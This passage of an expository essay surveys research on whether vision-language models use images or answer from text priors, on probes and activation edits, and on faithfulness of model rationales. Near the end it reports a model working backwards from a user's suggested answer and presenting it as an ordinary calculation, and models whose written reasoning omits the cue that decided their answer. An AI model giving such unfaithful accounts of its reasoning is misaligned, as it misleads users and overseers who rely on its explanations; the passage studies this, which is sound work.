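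Other benchmarks have similar faults. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, a test about diagrams, without the diagrams. It attributes this to questions whose wording leaves only one plausible answer and questions about facts that a language model has already learned.

A model that can answer without a picture may still use the picture when it has one. A doctor might correctly guess a diagnosis from the patient's history and still examine the scan. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone can't show whether a model used a picture it was given.

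Models do use images when the text doesn't supply the answer. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, five models averaged 12% accuracy on questions about scanned documents without the image and 89% with it. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found that removing the images from its easiest questions lowered accuracy by 34 to 61 percentage points. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

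On MedXpertQA-MM, the medical test in the table, the five models scored 41% without the images and 43% with them. GPT-5.1 scored nearly 22 points higher with the images on the same test. It could reason at length, while Ahmed and colleagues limited most models' answers to 128 tokens, which may have been too few to work through a scan.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models with and without images. Accuracy fell from 35.5% to 21.0% without the images, so they clearly helped. The remaining criticism is that only 9.2% of the replies without images stated that necessary visual evidence was missing.

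### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace this behaviour to the training loss. Let L_text be the lowest average loss that a model can reach from the questions alone, and L_image the lowest it can reach with the pictures as well. The difference is:

L_text − L_image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the picture. The difference is therefore the most that training can reward a model for using the picture.

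In the earlier collection of photographs, 40% of the skies are grey. When a model is asked whether the sky is grey, its best possible loss is 0.67 without the picture and close to zero with a clear one, so using the picture can lower the loss by almost 0.67 per question. Using the picture does not lower the loss on "why is the sky blue?", because the same paragraph is correct for every picture. By this argument, ordinary training does not reward a model for basing its explanation of a blue sky on the photograph.

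Training data also rarely contain missing or mismatched pictures, so models don't learn how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model. For each of 500 questions, they showed it a black picture, a wrong picture of the same general kind, and a wrong picture of a different kind. They counted how often it answered as if the picture supported the question:

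| | Black picture | Wrong, same kind | Wrong, different kind | Declined with the correct picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Trained only on correct pictures | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Also trained to decline the others | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

The original model often detected that a picture was wrong, so it was using the pictures to some extent. More training on ordinary examples made the problem worse. Training it to decline removed most of the mirages, and its accuracy with the correct pictures rose from 49% to 52%. But it also declined to answer 22% of the questions it should have attempted. This model's mirages came at least partly from what its training left out, and they don't show that it was unable to see.

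Swapping images is a more direct test than removing them, because the model still receives a real image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shuffled the images in a test about medical scans, and 71% of one model's predictions stayed the same. Some of those predictions may have been correct both times, since two scans can have the same answer to a yes-or-no question. Goyal and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by choosing pairs of images with different answers.

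### Pictures that contradict expectation

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures they averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the unaltered versions. They counted the altered animals' legs correctly only 2% of the time. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the test.

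A model that recognises a puma can answer "four" from memory, so the perfect scores on ordinary pictures don't prove that the models could count. Models trained specifically to count averaged only 36% on the altered pictures. The models may therefore have seen the altered pictures poorly and fallen back on the answer they expected, or they may have detected what was there and still given the expected answer.

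Vo and colleagues have some evidence that models answered from expectation rather than from the image. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%. This may have weakened the expectation, but it may also have made the parts easier to count. They also trained a simple classifier on the output of models' visual encoders, and it got the leg counts right 95% of the time. At least in those models, the encoder's output still contained the information about the extra leg.

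Relying on expectation can be rational. Suppose a model has learned that one dog in 100,000 has five legs, and what it detects in a picture is 100 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. The odds are still about 1,000 to 1 that the dog has four. Relying on expectation therefore works well on ordinary photographs, but it can make the model miss the unusual details that would need a special explanation.

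Later tests found a smaller but still large effect. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, altered object parts, numbers of objects, logos and brain scans. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78% on the originals to 47% on the altered pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 71% to 47%. The questions mentioned what was usual, which probably increased the errors. Enlarged views of the altered part helped these two models but gave little or no overall benefit to several open-weight models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the GPT-6 models or Claude Fable 5.2.

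Colour gives almost the opposite result. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, recoloured everyday objects to make, for example, a blue strawberry. They then asked three small models either what colour "this" strawberry was or what colour "most" strawberries are:

| | "This", normal colour | "This", altered colour | "Most", normal colour | "Most", altered colour |
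|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82% | 82% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85% | 84% | 87% | 47% |
| Janus-Pro | 87% | 83% | 85% | 43% |

The models reported the altered colour nearly as accurately as the normal one. They made mistakes when asked about strawberries in general, often giving the colour in the image instead of the one learned in training. So learned associations don't always override the image. The colour of a whole strawberry is much easier to detect than one extra leg, which probably accounts for much of the difference from the results of Vo and colleagues.

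Changing the colour in a picture can also test whether a model follows the rule it gives for its answer. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) gradually colours in line drawings to find how much colour an object needs before a model calls it red. It reports that people follow the rules they give for such judgements but vision-language models don't, so a model's stated rule was a poor guide to how it had chosen its answer.

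### Testing an explanation of the sky

An altered picture is a useful test only if prior knowledge clearly rules out what it shows. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) accepts a blue strawberry as a test item but rejects a white one, because white strawberries exist. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) likewise faults a question about the colour of a dragon fruit, which can be red or white. The sky is hard to use by this standard because it can naturally be blue, white, grey, orange or red.

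Researchers could instead show a model pictures of a clear sky and an overcast one, and ask "Why is the sky this colour?" about each. The question no longer reveals the colour, so a model that explains both correctly must have used the pictures. But it may have used them only to choose between two memorised paragraphs, one on air molecules and one on cloud droplets.

A harder pair would show a blue sky at noon and an equally blue one at twilight, when ozone contributes much more to the colour. If the model included ozone only in its explanation of the twilight picture, its explanations would depend on evidence such as the fading light on the ground, not just the colour of the sky.

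Researchers could also edit a photo to make the noon sky violet, then ask a model to explain the colour. A good answer would cast doubt on the picture or suggest an unusual cause. A model that had learned only the scattering law could still explain the violet fluently.

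## Evidence from inside the networks

Removing or altering a picture shows how a model's answers change, but not what produces them. On a model-based account, behaviour is only indirect evidence of understanding, because programs as different as LOOK-UP and EQUATION might give the same answers throughout a test.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* how misleading good behaviour can be. They imagine a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Anyone who checked only whether its moves were legal would conclude that it had learned the game.

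### Reading and editing a network's activity

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a vector of numbers called its *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on these vectors to predict some fact about the input, leaving the network itself unchanged. The simplest kind is linear:

p = softmax(Wh)

Here h is the vector of activations and W is a table of weights learned from examples. Vo and colleagues used a simple classifier in this way to recover animals' leg counts from the output of visual encoders.

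A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A network that names animals might also carry information about the weather in the photograph that has no effect on its answer. A powerful probe can also learn to compute the information itself, so researchers often train the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

An *activation edit* tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the activations partway through the computation and let the network finish:

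h′ = h + αv

The vector v is a direction that represents some fact, such as thick cloud, and α sets the strength of the change. If the output changes to what it should be when that fact is different, the network was using the information. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, applied to the network rather than to the weather.

### A board the network never saw

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to a network trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of opposing discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change colour. The network was trained to predict the next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, such as C4, and no information about the board, the colours of the discs or which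 squares are neighbours.

The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

A two-layer probe identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations to change one square in each of 1,000 positions, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edits cut the average number of mistakes per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, which the network could not have been recalling from its training, the average fell from 2.59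 to 0.06.

Li and colleagues found that linear probes worked badly, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Linear probes for "black" and "white" reached only about 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99.6%. Adding one of these directions to the activations changed a disc's colour as effectively as the earlier, more complicated edits. A probe can therefore miss information that a network represents if researchers describe it in the wrong terms, so failing to find a representation of cloud droplets would be weak evidence that a network has none.

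In the second half of a game, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, so it doesn't always depend on a complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses a simpler rule at this stage, since most of the remaining empty squares become legal moves as the board fills up. Edits to the network's internal board still work in these positions, so it apparently uses both a shortcut and a model of the board.

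These experiments are strong evidence that learning to predict can produce an internal model that a network uses. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves determines the board, whereas a photograph of a grey sky leaves much about its causes uncertain. The rules of a game also aren't causes, so an accurate model of the board provides only part of what a causal explanation needs.

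### A street map and a lost taxi

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" and "NW". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. Probes identified the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time.

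Two harder tests gave much worse results. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. The *compression score* measures how well a network respects this, with 1 as a perfect score. In the other test, the researchers forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a possible way to the destination:

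| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The researchers also tried to draw a street map from the random-walk network's routes. The map included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that all three networks were far from having recovered the real map.

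Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and disagreed. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they report identifying the taxi's location at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to "move" the taxi to another intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that led from there to the destination. It never did so without an edit, and did so in only 8% of trials when they substituted a random intersection.

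They trace the illegal turns to the network losing track of the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. In the test, the destination was typically 32 moves from the starting point, compared with about nine in training. Late in a long trip, the signal for the taxi's location sometimes became so weak that the representation of another intersection dominated, and the network chose a turn that was legal there but not where the taxi was.

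When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct location, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so much of that failure remained. Still, the edits show that the network had a good map and used it, even though the map drawn from its routes had seemed to rule that out.

The original conclusion is better supported for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the location for only 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17% in the one trained on altered distances. The earlier probes scored 91% or more partly because they were tested on every position in the test routes, which gave busy intersections more weight. Random walks constantly show what happens after a wrong turn, which shortest routes rarely do. This fits the Richens and Everitt theorem,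 which links having a causal model to performing well under many kinds of change.

### Orbits without gravity

Predicting planets' positions doesn't require knowing why they move. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that could predict planetary orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the laws Newton used to explain them. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is an exact match.

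They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, reasoning that a network which already represented Newton's quantities would need only a few examples. Given 1% of the forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they used software to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

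The comparison is somewhat unfair because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the positions determine its acceleration but not the force on it. This can't explain the whole failure, though. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass, and the network still did badly. It also failed in a version with two bodies of similar mass.

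In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to the form of the input. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary symbols, so it had to learn from the data which positions were close together, and it did so only roughly. A network can't recover a law that depends on distance if it doesn't represent distance accurately.

The researchers instead gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with noise added during training, and varied how many past positions the networks could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The researchers call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

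A little algebra makes the Newtonian result less surprising. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is roughly:

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_previous + aΔt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and a is its acceleration due to gravity. A network that receives only the present and previous positions must compute something equivalent to a, which is proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues also used probes without making edits, so they did not show that either network used the information the probes detected.

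The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only prediction can therefore favour a good description over a causal explanation. The same could happen to a network trained on photographs of skies.

### From small networks to large ones

Researchers choose games, streets and orbits because they know the correct answer and can check the activations against it. The networks trained on these tasks start from random weights and learn from only one kind of sequence. A frontier model's training data also includes many written statements of Newton's law, so a small network's failure to discover the law is weak evidence about whether a frontier model represents it.

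A model may not use the law even if its training text included it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor. But the instructions didn't identify the values as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. It shows that these models, all from 2025, often failed to recognise that a familiar law applied, but it doesn't show that they lacked the law.

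In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in larger language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21.

Structured representations aren't limited to toy networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who decoded the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from the activations of Llama-2, a language model trained on ordinary text. Representing where cities are is not the same as having a causal model, however, and none of these experiments used images. They make it plausible that a vision-language model could contain a usable model of clouds and light, but they don't show that any does.

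### Tracing the steps behind an answer

A large model's activations are difficult to interpret directly. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method in which researchers replace parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute trained to imitate those parts. They can then draw a graph of how the substitute's components influence one another on the way to an answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, components for Dallas activated components for Texas, which contributed to the answer, "Austin". Replacing the Texas components with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model had therefore used an intermediate step without writing it down. The graph also contained a direct link from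 Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step reasoning, much as in the Othello network.

Other traces didn't match the model's own account. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. This correctly explains why the sum is 95, but not how the model calculated it.

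In another example, the user suggested an answer to a calculation that the model couldn't do. The model worked backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate value that would lead to it, then presented the steps as an ordinary calculation.

These traces are more informative than probes because Lindsey and colleagues tested many of the proposed steps by editing the original model. But the substitute model only approximates the original, and they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples show that genuine intermediate steps and unfaithful rationales both occur, but not how often each does.

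### How often rationales leave out the deciding cue

Without examining a model's internals, researchers can estimate how often its rationales are unfaithful. They add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B, and select the cases where the model switches to B. The cue very probably caused the switch, so a faithful rationale should mention it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether models mention the cues they use to answer multiple-choice questions. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue it had used in only 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models wrote out long reasoning before answering, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

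These rates show that a detailed rationale can omit what decided the answer, even when the cue is easy to put into words. They apply only to two models from early 2025 and to cues that the researchers planted in text, so they don't measure how often a model leaves out a visual cue, such as the umbrellas that led it to call a sky grey.

### Detecting answers that don't rest on the picture

Activations might reveal when a model isn't relying on a picture. *Mirage Probes* tests this on two open vision-language models, with 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if it instead said it couldn't answer.

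To stop probes from relying on the topic, the researchers reworded each question four times and looked for cases in which the wording changed the label. This gave pairs of replies with different labels about the same image and nearly the same question. Linear probes trained on these pairs were right 57% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that received only the words of the replies scored between 45% and 67%. The activations therefore seem to contain information that the words of the replies don't, although on one medical test the smaller model's probes beat the word classifier by only a few points.

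Another kind of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and scored 71% to 97%. Its task was easier because the researchers had assigned the labels by comparing the same two conditions. It also requires running the model twice, and anyone who does that can compare the replies directly.

The labels are only a rough guide. A model might guess pneumonia without a scan, then correctly identify it from the scan in similar words. The researchers would label the second reply mirage-like even though it was based on the image. They also made no edits, and they describe their central claim as correlational. The probes are a promising way to flag suspicious answers, but not yet a reliable test of whether a particular answer used the image.

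The study also proposes that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. To measure how much the text helps, the researchers compare the probability of the correct answer a* given the question Q with its probability given only "What is the answer?", written Q₀:

PHI = log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | Q₀)

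For the smaller model, the average was 1.20 on the university questions of MMMU-Pro, so the text made the correct answer much more likely. The average was −0.41 on a set of radiology questions, so the text made the correct answer less likely, yet mirages were still common. The researchers suggest that the model imagined a scan there. That would explain the pattern, but only editing the supposed imaginary picture could confirm it.

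### A missing causal model or an unreported one

A network may give a bad explanation because it has no causal model of the scene and can only repeat explanations from its training text. Or it may have a causal model and use it to reach its answer, but write a rationale that describes something else. The Abstraction Gap can't distinguish between these failures, because either could cause a network to fail to write a causal chain.

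The taxi networks trained on shortest routes are the clearest examples of a missing model, since neither their routes nor their activations showed a good map. Claude's account of how it adds is an example of the failure to report, although arithmetic involves no causes. The random-walk taxi network had a good map but sometimes applied it to the wrong place, which is a different problem. GPT-6 Sol may have made a similar mistake in its answer about the upside-down robot.

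The remedy also depends on the failure. If a network lacks a causal model, developers might supply one by training it on data that show the effects of more kinds of change, as data from random walks do. If it has the knowledge but doesn't report it, they would need to train it to give more faithful rationales or read the reasons from its activations.

Editing a model's activations could help to tell the failures apart in the case of the sky. Researchers could find the direction that represents thick cloud in a vision-language model, show the model an overcast photograph, and edit the activations towards a clear sky. They would then ask the model what colour the sky is and why. If the answer changed to "blue" and the explanation changed from droplets to air molecules, the representation of cloud would be affecting both. If the colour changed but the explanation still mentioned droplets, the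 explanation would not describe what had produced the answer. If neither changed, the direction might contain information that the model doesn't use.

Even if both changed, the network could be switching between two memorised paragraphs. To test for a causal model, the researchers would need to edit something less familiar, such as the size of the droplets, and check whether the predicted colour changed in the right direction.
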